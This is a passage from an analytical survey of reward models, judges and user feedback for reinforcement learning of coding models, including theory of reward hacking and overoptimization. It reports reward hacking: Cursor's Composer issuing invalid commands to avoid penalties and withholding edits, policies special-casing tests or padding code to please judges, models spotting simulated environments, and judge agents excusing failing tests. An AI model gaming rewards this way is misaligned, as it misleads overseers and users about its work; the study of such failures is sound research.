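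The researchers then used CodeScaler's score as the GRPO reward in place of test results. Because the model doesn't run the code, it might give a high score to a program that can't run. So they checked that each answer contained a single block of syntactically valid code, and gave 0 to any that didn't. For valid code with raw score r, the reward was log(1 + e^r), which is always above 0. A raw score of −2 becomes 0.13, while a score of 10 hardly changes.

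Policies trained on CodeScaler did slightly better than policies trained on the tests. The 8B policy averaged 38.6% on the four benchmarks with CodeScaler and 37.0% with the tests, and the 14B policy averaged 43.4% with CodeScaler and 39.1% with the tests. On two larger problem sets with machine-written tests, the gains were 0.6 to 2.2 points.

CodeScaler is trained on test results but can outperform the tests, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the finer scale of its scores. When all of a policy's attempts at a hard problem fail, the tests give no signal, but CodeScaler can still assign the highest score to the attempt that looks closest to correct.

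The researchers also added 20,000 generated problems that had no tests. They report a gain of 14.6 points over the untrained model, but most of it doesn't depend on the new problems, since the policy averaged 39.6% with them and 38.6% without. CodeScaler still depends on good tests because its labels come from them. A version trained on attempts graded by machine-written tests produced a weaker policy, which scored 11.6% instead of 16.0% on problems from the contest site Codeforces.

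### Scoring an agent's whole attempt

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to read entire trajectories from repository work, which are long. The model was trained on single trajectories rather than pairs, and it predicts the word YES if the attempt resolved the issue and NO if it didn't. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. The training labels again came from tests. The model had to handle very long inputs, since with room for 32,000 tokens it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories.

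The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with several rewards. Their best one combined the learned score with test results:

- 1 plus the score if the tests pass
- the score alone if they fail
- the score minus 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

A passing patch with a score of 0.3 gets a reward of 1.3, and a failing patch with a score of 0.8 gets 0.8. A passing patch always gets at least as much as a failing one, and the learned score ranks the patches within each group.

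The policy trained on this combined reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the one trained on tests alone. The difference is only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the combined reward also led to scores 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks, so chance is a less likely explanation. Training on the learned score alone did about as well as training on tests on those four. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave faster progress at first but weaker results later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the score.

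### Paying for quality only when the tests pass

Shum and colleagues still give a failing attempt a reward of up to 1 for looking good. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that reward. Their reward model scores the reasoning the policy writes before its code, not the code itself. To train it, they had a language model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. They fitted the reward model to pairs of these versions with the Bradley-Terry loss.

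The reward is 1 for the correct format, plus 1 for passing all the tests, plus a reasoning score between 0 and 1 that counts only if the tests pass. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 58.5% on a set of coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after the same training without the reasoning score and 50.4% before training.

The gate made a large difference. When Fan and colleagues instead added the reasoning score to every attempt, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the policy's results on new problems stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed also worked less well than the strict gate. The ungated run is an early example of overoptimizing a learned score, the main concern of researchers who distrust any fixed reward.

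*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that needs no separate reward model. The policy compares its own trajectories, and these comparisons adjust the test-based reward within limits that keep the reward for every passing trajectory above the reward for any failing one.

Giving the quality bonus only to patches that pass the tests does not correct errors in the tests. A patch that passes by special-casing the tests would still get its bonus, and a correct patch that the tests wrongly reject would get none. Better reasoning also doesn't guarantee better code. Fan and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that checks whether a number is a perfect square. The policy trained only on tests wrote a version that does not handle negative numbers. The ReCode policy's version handles them, but it calculates the root with floating-point arithmetic, which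 can miss a perfect square when the number is very large. The test-only policy's version avoids this error by using an exact integer root.

### Static analysis as a reward

Another way to score more than correctness is to count faults with existing tools. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several static analysers for Python with checks of their own. The checks cover maintainability, security, performance and reliability, and detect problems such as unused variables, weak encryption and missing type information. Each issue has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor note to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, the quality score is 1 / (1 + W). A single low-severity issue (weight 1) lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and a single medium-severity issue (weight 2.5) lowers it from 1 to 0.29.

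The total reward weighted format at 20%, the share of tests passed at 30% and the quality score at 50%. A correctly formatted program that passes every test but has one medium-severity issue earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. A correctly formatted program that has no issues but passes no tests earns more, at 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 generated problems, with and without the quality score in the reward. Training with the score raised it on held-out problems for all three models. The share of tests passed rose from 56.7% to 69.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and hardly changed for a Llama model of similar size, but it fell from 30.5% to 21.7% for OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter model. The paper's conclusion that correctness didn't suffer is therefore wrong for OLMo. OLMo was also the weakest of the three at programming, and writing clean code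 that fails was probably the easiest way for it to get reward.

Static checks can also improve correctness when tests give too little signal. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewards for diffusion models, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it word by word. One of these models, DiffuCoder, scored 67.1% on the short problems of HumanEval when trained on static checks, compared with 53.9% when trained on tests. The gap was much smaller on the harder LiveCodeBench, at 15.5% compared with 14.9%. Rewarding only correct syntax led to a score of 7.3% on LiveCodeBench.

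### Whether accuracy on pairs predicts training results

Training a policy on every candidate reward model would take a lot of compute, so developers usually compare the models by how many pairs they rank correctly. This works only if accuracy on pairs predicts how good the trained policy will be.

Paul and colleagues use accuracy as their measure partly because Frick and colleagues (2025) found that it correlated strongly with performance after training. But they also cite Fluri and colleagues (2025), who found that a reward model's training loss poorly predicts *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Both findings can be true. A low loss means the model ranks its training pairs well, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards code that may not resemble those pairs. If the model overrates one unusual kind of bad code, its average accuracy barely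 falls, yet the policy may learn to write that kind of code.

Newer results on code suggest that accuracy is an unreliable guide. The next table combines measurements from two studies. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8B policy with each of five reward models and measured the reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench, a general benchmark of pairs. Paul and colleagues tested the same five models on their own correctness pairs and on the doctored pairs, for which the table gives the average over three languages. All figures are percentages.

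| Reward model | RM-Bench | Correctness pairs | Doctored pairs | Policy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeScaler-8B | 84.1 | 87.4 | 73.5 | 38.6 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 82.9 | 85.6 | 72.2 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 78.8 | 80.9 | 62.9 | 35.4 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 72.2 | 82.5 | 62.8 | 33.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 81.5 | 87.3 | 57.1 | 29.3 |

Within the CodeScaler family, more accurate reward models produce better policies, but this relationship doesn't hold between families. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B is almost as accurate as CodeScaler-8B on correctness pairs, yet its policy finished more than nine points lower. Some of that gap arose because the Skywork run lacked the checks for valid code. When Zhu and colleagues added them, its average rose to about 32%, which is still the lowest of the five.

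Ranking the five reward models by accuracy on doctored pairs gives the same order as ranking them by the policies trained with them. This makes sense, since a policy in training constantly produces code that the reward model might score too highly. But the match is only suggestive, because there are just five models, three of them are from the same family, and CodeScaler-1.7B and AceCodeRM-7B are practically tied. The two teams may also have used different releases of CodeScaler.

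A reward model's ability to pick the best of several attempts is no better a guide to how well it will work in training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their model that were about equally good at this, improving an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards in training, one gave steady progress and the other made training collapse. The version that gave steady progress scored a success above a failure 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the other, so accuracy on pairs did predict the outcome here. But its scores were also better *calibrated*, meaning that they matched the real chance of success more closely, and a comparison of two models can't show which difference mattered.

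Accuracy on pairs also doesn't guarantee that a model can pick good code from a longer list. Athene-RM-70B had the highest overall accuracy of the existing models that Paul and colleagues tested. But when it scored 40 solutions to a contest problem, its top ten included a fully correct one only 25% to 29% of the time. The figure for CodeScaler-8B, which had slightly lower overall accuracy, was about 95%.

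### Measures of quality after training

Zhu and colleagues, Shum and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all judged their trained policies by tests on new problems, as did *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. This is better than reporting the reward, because a policy that had only learned to raise the reward model's score would do badly on the tests. But the tests measure only correctness, and CodeScaler and SWE-RM also learned from labels from tests. Their results are good evidence that a learned score can extend tests or partly replace them, but they don't show that it captures what tests miss.

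Themis covers those qualities, but without a trained policy there is no way to know whether raising its readability score would produce more readable code.

Only Robeyns and Aitchison asked people to judge the code after training. They showed expert annotators unlabeled pairs of solutions, in random order, from the Qwen model trained with and without the quality score. The annotators preferred the solution from the version trained with the score in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is independent evidence, although the reward was a set of hand-written checks, not a learned model. It also covers only one of the three models, and not the one whose correctness fell. The annotators picked whichever snippet looked better to them, so visible features such as type hints may have influenced them, and nobody had to change the code afterwards.

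## The view that quality must be judged in use, by agents and by users

Tests, proofs and most reward models assess a program by its outputs or its text, but most people judge software by using it, and many faults appear only then. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game that compiles but freezes when the scene changes, or whose character moves out of step with its animation. Either fault is obvious within seconds of playing the game but may go unnoticed in the code.

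Some researchers therefore want the verifier to use the software, or want to learn from the people who asked for it. Users know what they wanted, including anything they forgot to put in the request. *The Verification Horizon* describes three versions of this approach: judges for web pages, a method for learning from users' replies, and an agent that inspects a whole codebase.

### A checklist for web pages

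The Qwen team's simpler judge for web pages, a rubric judge, assesses pages without operating them. It receives the user's request, the page's source code, any errors the browser logged, and several screenshots, including one with hidden panels expanded. It scores the page from 0 to 10 on each item of a checklist. The checklists average 25.9 items, of which 37.7% concern function and 19.0% content. The rest cover visual design, layout, user experience and technical quality.

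The judge is prompted not to be generous. It should give 2 to 5 to a feature that exists but doesn't work, and choose the lower score when undecided between two. Written criteria also increased agreement among the human annotators and made them less likely to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

### Agreement on models and on single pages

The Qwen team checked the judge by comparing its scores with human annotations for eight models on 671 tasks. In the table, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the judge and the annotators rank the models in the same order, and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The next column, derived from another correlation that the team reports, shows how many of the 28 pairs of models the judge and the annotators put in the same order. The last column shows their agreement on individual comparisons between two pages.

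| Judge and prompt | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the same order | Agreement on individual comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.810 | 24 of 28 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.810 | 24 of 28 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 36.1% |

Agreement was below 50% probably because many ties stayed in the count and the judge seldom matched them, though *The Verification Horizon* doesn't explain how the team counted ties. With 28 pairs of models and 671 tasks, there were 18,788 possible comparisons, and the team counted 15,698. If those included no ties, the judge picked the worse page more often than the better one yet still ranked the models almost as people did, which is hard to believe.

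Ties are common in this kind of work. For *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators compared one model's web pages with those of four others and judged 17.5% to 42.5% of the comparisons to be ties, depending on the opponent. If 42.5% of comparisons are ties, a judge that never declares a tie can agree with people at most 57.5% of the time, and choosing a winner at random would match their verdicts about 29% of the time. By that standard, agreement of 34% to 41% is only slightly better than chance.

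Other studies report higher agreement. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), the best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with experts on 70.34% of 654 comparisons. The 109 ties were particularly difficult. Chi and colleagues removed ties from 6,858 comparisons by users of a public website, and one judge that read only the code agreed with those users 65.6% of the time. So a judge that reads code probably gets about two in three comparisons right when there is no tie.

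A judge can make this many mistakes and still rank models well. Suppose model A makes the better page on 70% of tasks, and a judge picks the better page 65% of the time. The judge will pick A's page on about 56% of tasks (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35), so over 671 tasks it will rank A first almost every time.

Training doesn't benefit from this averaging. GRPO compares several attempts by one policy at one task, so each judging mistake directly changes an advantage. Those attempts are also likely to be more alike than pages by different models, which makes them harder to compare. Random mistakes mostly slow training, because they push the policy in different directions on different tasks, but a consistent mistake, such as overrating long code, pushes it the same way at every step. The last column of the table is therefore what matters for training, and Qwen3.7-Plus does better there, although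 it ranked the models slightly less well.

### Operating the page

A static judge can see that a shop page has a price filter, but not whether the filter works. The Qwen team's *interactive judge* tries it out:

1. A program extracts the page's structure and the keys it responds to, and the system draws up a checklist of critical and detailed requirements.
2. A planner model writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form or pressing a key.
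3. A browser carries out the list and records the screen and any changes to the page.
4. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting an agent choose each click after seeing the result of the last one, and it avoids mistakes that build up over many decisions. But the planner can't react, so if an unexpected pop-up covers the filter, the remaining clicks may do nothing.

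Seeing a page in use can improve a model's judgement by a few percentage points. In Chi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with users 65.6% of the time when given only code, 67.6% when also given a screenshot, and 69.1% when given a recording of another model taking 30 actions on the page. A reward model that they trained on 20,160 earlier comparisons improved from 68.2% to 70.2%. A third judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, showed no clear improvement.

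They also had a judge decide whether games met 412 requirements, such as whether the player can stand on platforms. Accuracy rose from 77.0% for an agent that examined only the code to 81.6% for a judge that also had a record of play. But the games failed 323 of the 412 requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as failed would have been right 78.4% of the time. Also, most of the labels came from users' complaints, which tend to be about faults that are easy to see in play.

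### Longer code for higher scores

The stronger evidence for interactive judging comes from training. The Qwen team trained policies with a static visual judge, a static hybrid judge or the interactive judge as the reward. The static judges rewarded ever longer code, and the policies learned to raise their scores by writing more and more styling and script. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

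A richer page may need more code. But a checklist judge that reads code looks for signs that the policy implemented each item, and extra code supplies more signs whether or not it works. *The Verification Horizon* attributes the interactive judge's resistance to a reward based on how the page behaves. This can't be the whole explanation, because that judge also reads the source code. The recording probably helps it discount code that has no visible effect.

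Chi and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison between two reward models, one given only code and the other only recordings. Training with the recording-based model led to 35.7% less growth in code length, and the share of websites that failed to build was 7.2 percentage points lower. They describe the quality of the websites as comparable.

The Qwen team also used its interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts for fine-tuning. The model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. Ratings on that benchmark varied by up to 30 points when the team repeated parts of the process, so the 36-point gain is only a little larger than the noise. The human evaluation is better evidence that people preferred the pages, but the team compared the result with the model before fine-tuning, so choosing attempts with a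 static judge might have helped too.

### Inspecting a whole codebase

Web pages are small enough to click through, but an entire project that a policy builds from a written specification may have hundreds of behaviours to check, and the specification leaves most of the design open. For these tasks, the Qwen team uses an agent that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the project and runs its own tests. The agent reports the share of checklist items that pass and an overall quality score.

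The team tried the agent on 104 tasks, each with up to four projects by different models, and compared its scores with the results of existing test suites. Early versions approved plausible code without running it. They sometimes repaired a bug before evaluating the project, or dismissed a failing test by arguing that the project's behaviour was acceptable. The team changed the prompt to correct each of these problems. In the table, Kendall's τ is 1 if the agent orders every pair of projects as the tests do, and 0 if it gets as many pairs wrong as right.

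| Main change to the prompt | Agent picked the project with the best test results | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run tests instead of only reading code | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| Check that the whole project works | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| Don't repair the project or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| Read only the code that matters | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| Add long lists of rules | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The last change made the agent worse at picking the best project, which the team attributes to giving the model more rules than it could follow. With the fourth prompt, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4% and a τ of 0.579. A pass from Opus was still fairly weak evidence of quality. Projects it scored 8 or higher, the threshold for a pass, averaged 0.615 on the tests, compared with 0.572 for projects it scored 7 or higher.

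The Qwen team prefers the agent's overall score to its checklist pass rate, and reports that the overall score consistently tracks test results better. In the table, this holds for the last two prompts but not the first three. The comparison is also limited because it grades the agent by its agreement with tests, when the agent was used because tests miss things. A disagreement could be the agent's mistake or a fault that the tests missed.

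The evidence that this judge improves training is weak. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 trajectories that the judge had scored at 8 or more finished with 23.52 points on whole-project tasks, while one fine-tuned on 9,139 random trajectories finished with 21.61. But a third run, on all 19,050 trajectories, scored 23.14, 21.15 and 24.75 at successive checkpoints. The 1.91-point difference could therefore be noise, and the unfiltered run did best in the end. Fine-tuning also demands less of the judge than reinforcement learning does, because the judge only has to select good projects, not rank all of them.

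### Confirming a suspected fault

An agent that writes tests can still dismiss the failures it finds. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) don't leave that decision to the model that looks for failures. A *critic* model reads the policy's program and proposes one input that it predicts will make the program fail. A separate *validator* decides whether it did by running the program on that input and comparing the result with a reference solution's.

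The method starts from the observation that a program is correct only if it passes every possible test. If R(a, c) is 1 when program a passes test c and 0 when it fails, the program's true reward is

R(a) = the minimum of R(a, c) over all tests c

Nobody can run every test, so the critic searches for the test on which the program scores lowest. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0 if the program fails the proposed test, and the reverse if it passes. Training both models makes the policy's programs harder to break and the critic better at breaking them.

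One of their examples is a function that changes the size of a drawing canvas. The policy's version created a new blank canvas and lost the drawing. Before training, the critic proposed enlarging an empty canvas, which wouldn't reveal the fault. After training, it proposed enlarging a canvas with four filled pixels, which would show that the drawing was lost.

Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this method on 2,000 problems, and its average on a set of coding benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on ordinary tests instead, with about 22,000 problems, raised the average to 52.3, while training on a learned reward model lowered it to 49.1. The method also used about 192,000 test runs, compared with 7.86 million. When they started from a stronger version of the same model, the lead over ordinary tests was only 0.7 points.

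When Wu and colleagues stopped training the critic, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The frozen critic had begun to repeat slight variations of earlier tests. This fits the Qwen team's claim that verifiers must keep changing, although the effect on the policy was small. The final HumanEval scores were 92.1% and 93.3%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

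The method depends on an accurate validator. Here, another language model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the original tests. If a reference is wrong on an unusual input, the validator will reject a correct program. In a separate experiment on writing biographies, training on random validator verdicts made the policy slightly less accurate. The method is also limited to rewarding what a validator can confirm, and no quick check could confirm a critic's suspicion that a function will be hard to change next year.

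### Learning from what users reply

Users can judge things that no validator covers, and they do it without being asked. The Qwen team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers at its own company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The team used a language model to label each reply from the engineers as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response, instead of asking them for ratings.

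Some replies are easy to label, such as "start over". For the rest, the team wrote detailed rules:

- If a user runs the assistant's code and pastes in the resulting error, the reply is negative.
- "Did you forget to add the index?" is negative too, because the user already knows the answer.
- A request to add a field "based on this data structure" is positive, because the user is building on the assistant's work.
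- "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" is neutral, because "okay" may only introduce the next task.
- A reply that contains both praise and a complaint counts as negative.

The labelling model also had to quote the words that supported each label and choose neutral if it was unsure. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users usually just ask for the next thing, so a reply without feedback is weak evidence of approval, and this method learns mostly from complaints.

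The team chose not to train a reward model on these labels, since a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. It trained the policy on them directly with a method called *Span-KTO*. A *span* is everything the assistant wrote in response to one request. Each positive or negative span S gets an implicit reward:

r(S) = sum over the tokens in S of [log p(token) − log p_ref(token)]

Here p is the probability that the policy gives to a token, and p_ref is the probability that the model gave it before this training. So r(S) is positive if the policy has become more likely to write the span. The method subtracts z, a running average of these rewards, and calculates the loss:

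- for a positive span, −sigmoid(β × (r(S) − z))
- for a negative span, −sigmoid(−β × (r(S) − z))

The best setting for β was 0.01. With this setting, a rejected response whose reward is 50 above the average has a loss of −sigmoid(−0.5), or −0.38. If training lowers the reward to 50 below the average, the loss falls to −0.62. Training therefore makes rejected responses less likely and approved ones more likely. On neutral spans, the policy only learns to predict the text.

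The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates every response, including the rejected ones. Span-KTO raised the share of tasks solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on the company's internal benchmark. The gain may be larger on the internal benchmark partly because it resembles the training data, which came from the same company.

Leaving out the rejected responses lowered the average on three public benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%, and Span-KTO reached 47.8%. A response that a user rejects often contains many sensible steps before the mistake, and a policy trained without them loses useful examples.

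These are good results for training data from normal work, but the benchmarks again rely mostly on tests, so they don't show that users were more satisfied.

### Training on live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has measured users' reactions more directly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its Composer model on users' responses. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns the responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on benchmarks before releasing it again. The cycle takes about five hours.

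One reason to train on real users is that simulations differ from real work. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and then tries tricks that earn reward there. Simulating a computer is also much easier than simulating the person using it.

In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These improvements are small, and the measures are probably close to what the model was trained to improve. But unlike benchmark scores, these results come from people doing their own work.

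The same account describes two ways Composer earned reward without helping anyone. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

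Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to hide, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. But both hacks worked because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor found the second hack by monitoring how often the model edited code, not through the reward.

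Users can also approve bad code in good faith. The Qwen team's labelling rules exclude such approvals from the positive examples. They give the case of a user who accepts a recursive function after looking only at its first line, although the function never stops calling itself. However, the labelling model has to detect the bug from a summary of the conversation, without running any code. It labelled 98.9% of users' verdicts as reasonable, which may mean that it rarely found hidden faults.

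Maintainability is the hardest quality for users to judge in time. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code completion system whose reward depends on whether the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion within 10 seconds. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. The undefined variable that Liu, Widyasari and colleagues found in a popular project took 42 days to fix, and a model updated every five hours could have gone through about 200 updates in that time.

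The complaints show the same bias towards early problems. Among the negative replies in the Qwen team's data, 56.6% were about code that didn't work and 21.1% about misunderstood requests. The rest concerned omissions, unrequested changes, slow work and poor communication. There was no category for code that is hard to maintain, and when one user objected that a fix would become unmanageable as the project grew, the team classified the complaint as inefficiency. Cursor expects feedback to become slower and more informative as agents take on longer tasks and users judge finished work instead of single edits. That would help with faults that appear within a few hours, but a maintainer's review would still be a better guide to faults that take months to appear.

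## The view that any fixed score fails under enough training

Cursor had to change its reward after Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen team argues that every developer will have to keep making such changes. The paper's central claim is that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy grows more capable, so the verifier must change along with the policy. The team calls this *co-evolution*.

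This view starts from the premise that people can't fully describe what they want from a program, and often notice a missing requirement only when they see code that lacks it. Any verifier can therefore only approximate the user's intent. At first, the policy raises its score mostly by writing better code. As it improves, it also finds ways to score well without doing what the user intended, and training reinforces them. Developers then repair the verifier, and training improves the code again until the policy learns to exploit the new verifier too.

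The claim covers two failures, reward hacking and *saturation*. A score saturates when it stops distinguishing between attempts, as when all eight attempts at the leap-year bug pass. Few people dispute that any set of tests saturates once a policy passes them all, but saturation doesn't make the code worse. The dispute is about whether hacking is just as certain.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

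The Qwen team says a verifier should be *scalable*, *faithful* and *robust*. A scalable verifier is efficient enough to give as many verdicts as training needs. A faithful one gives verdicts that reflect what the user wants, not a narrow substitute. A robust one stays accurate on unusual or deliberately misleading code, even while a policy trains against its verdicts.

According to the Qwen team, most existing verifiers meet only two of the three demands of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

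These ratings are generous. Tests in the Arctic-SWE pool often accepted wrong patches, so they weren't very robust. The Qwen team's own checklist judge for web pages disagreed with annotators on most individual comparisons, so its faithfulness is also doubtful.

The claim depends mainly on robustness, because a faithful verifier that takes little compute could stay fixed forever if no policy could exploit it. The team cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, as independent support for its doubts. The theorem shows that no general procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. But a training loop doesn't need such a procedure, because it can withhold the full reward from any program that the verifier can't prove correct, as Ma and colleagues did with formal proofs. The theorem also applies equally to programs by weak and strong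 policies, so it gives no reason to expect a verifier to get worse as the policy improves.

### When a score can never mislead

To support its statement that hacking is inevitable, the Qwen team cites a mathematical paper. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward could ever lower the true reward. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

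J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the average total that policy π earns under the first reward, and J₂(π) is the average total it earns under the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, meaning that raising one never lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms has both a higher proxy score and a lower true value than another. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the attic is worth 1 point to the owner and the other two rooms are worth 2.

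The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot always follows a fixed plan. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 1 point from the proxy and 2 from the owner. Another robot might clean the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise do nothing, which averages 1.2 points from both the proxy and the owner. The proxy scores the second robot higher, but the owner is 0.8 points worse off with it.

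Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that earn close to the maximum reward doesn't help. The proof covers settings with a finite number of states and actions, but it is relevant to language models because they choose their words partly at random.

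It also sets a very high standard for tests, because a single false positive is enough to make a test suite hackable. If one policy correctly fixes the leap-year bug in 60% of its attempts and fails the tests in the rest, while another passes by special-casing the tests in 70% of its attempts, the second policy scores higher even though it never fixes the bug.

However, the proof doesn't show that hacking is inevitable. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse one. They also count as hackable if the only mismatch is a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as one that leads a robot to solve climate change while it is learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee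 of hacking". They cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues designed proxy rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five.

The result also changes when there are only finitely many policies to compare, such as a set of saved checkpoints, because useful unhackable rewards then always exist. Run A in the first section is an example, since its three checkpoints rank in the same order by test results as by code quality. But a developer can't tell in advance whether a particular test suite will rank checkpoints in the same order as code quality.

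### A correlation that breaks under optimization

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking in a way that is closer to what worries developers. They start from a *reference policy*, which for a coding assistant could be the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to train on it. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, such a proxy is hackable if

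J(π*) < J(π_ref)

where J is the average true reward, π* is the policy that earns the most from the proxy, and π_ref is the reference policy. In other words, the proxy is a good guide to ordinary behaviour, but optimizing it fully leaves things worse than they were at the start.

The eight attempts at the leap-year bug show how this can happen. Four pass the tests, and three of those are the only good ones, so the correlation between passing and being good is 0.77. If training produced a policy that always special-cases the tests, the pass rate would rise from 50% to 100% while the share of good code fell from 37.5% to zero. But a policy that always repairs the leap-year rule would also pass every time and earn the same maximum reward, and the definition isn't enough to predict which policy training will produce.

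Laidlaw's definition counts fewer cases as hacking than Skalse's does. Run B in the first section ended with 25% good code, down from 30% at the start. If full optimization of the test score led to that last checkpoint, the tests would be hackable under Laidlaw's definition. If the run had ended at 32%, below its peak but above its start, the policy would have been overoptimized without meeting the definition. Most of the trained policies in the previous sections did better on held-out tests than the models they started from, so by this standard their rewards hadn't failed yet, at least as far as tests can measure.

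### Curves for quality against training

Neither definition predicts how much optimization it takes for quality to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) is the best-known attempt to measure this. Its experiments, which didn't involve code, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement as the standard of quality, and optimized policies against other reward models that only approximated it.

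They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by its *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score changed as follows:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b × log d)

In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers without being changed, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The constant a determines how quickly quality improves at first, and b determines how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. Both depend on the reward model's size and how much data it was trained on.

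As an example, take the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly an upper limit. The gain in quality is then:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance from the start (d) | Gain in quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

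The reward model's score keeps rising down the table, because the highest score among 10,000 answers is on average at least as high as the highest among 147. A developer who watched only that score would not see that quality peaks at 147 answers. Quality declines slowly after that, however. With these values, choosing from 10,000 answers, nearly 70 times as many as at the peak, still keeps four-fifths of the gain, and quality returns to its starting level only at about 24 million answers.

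Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve quality and to overoptimize. The relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods.

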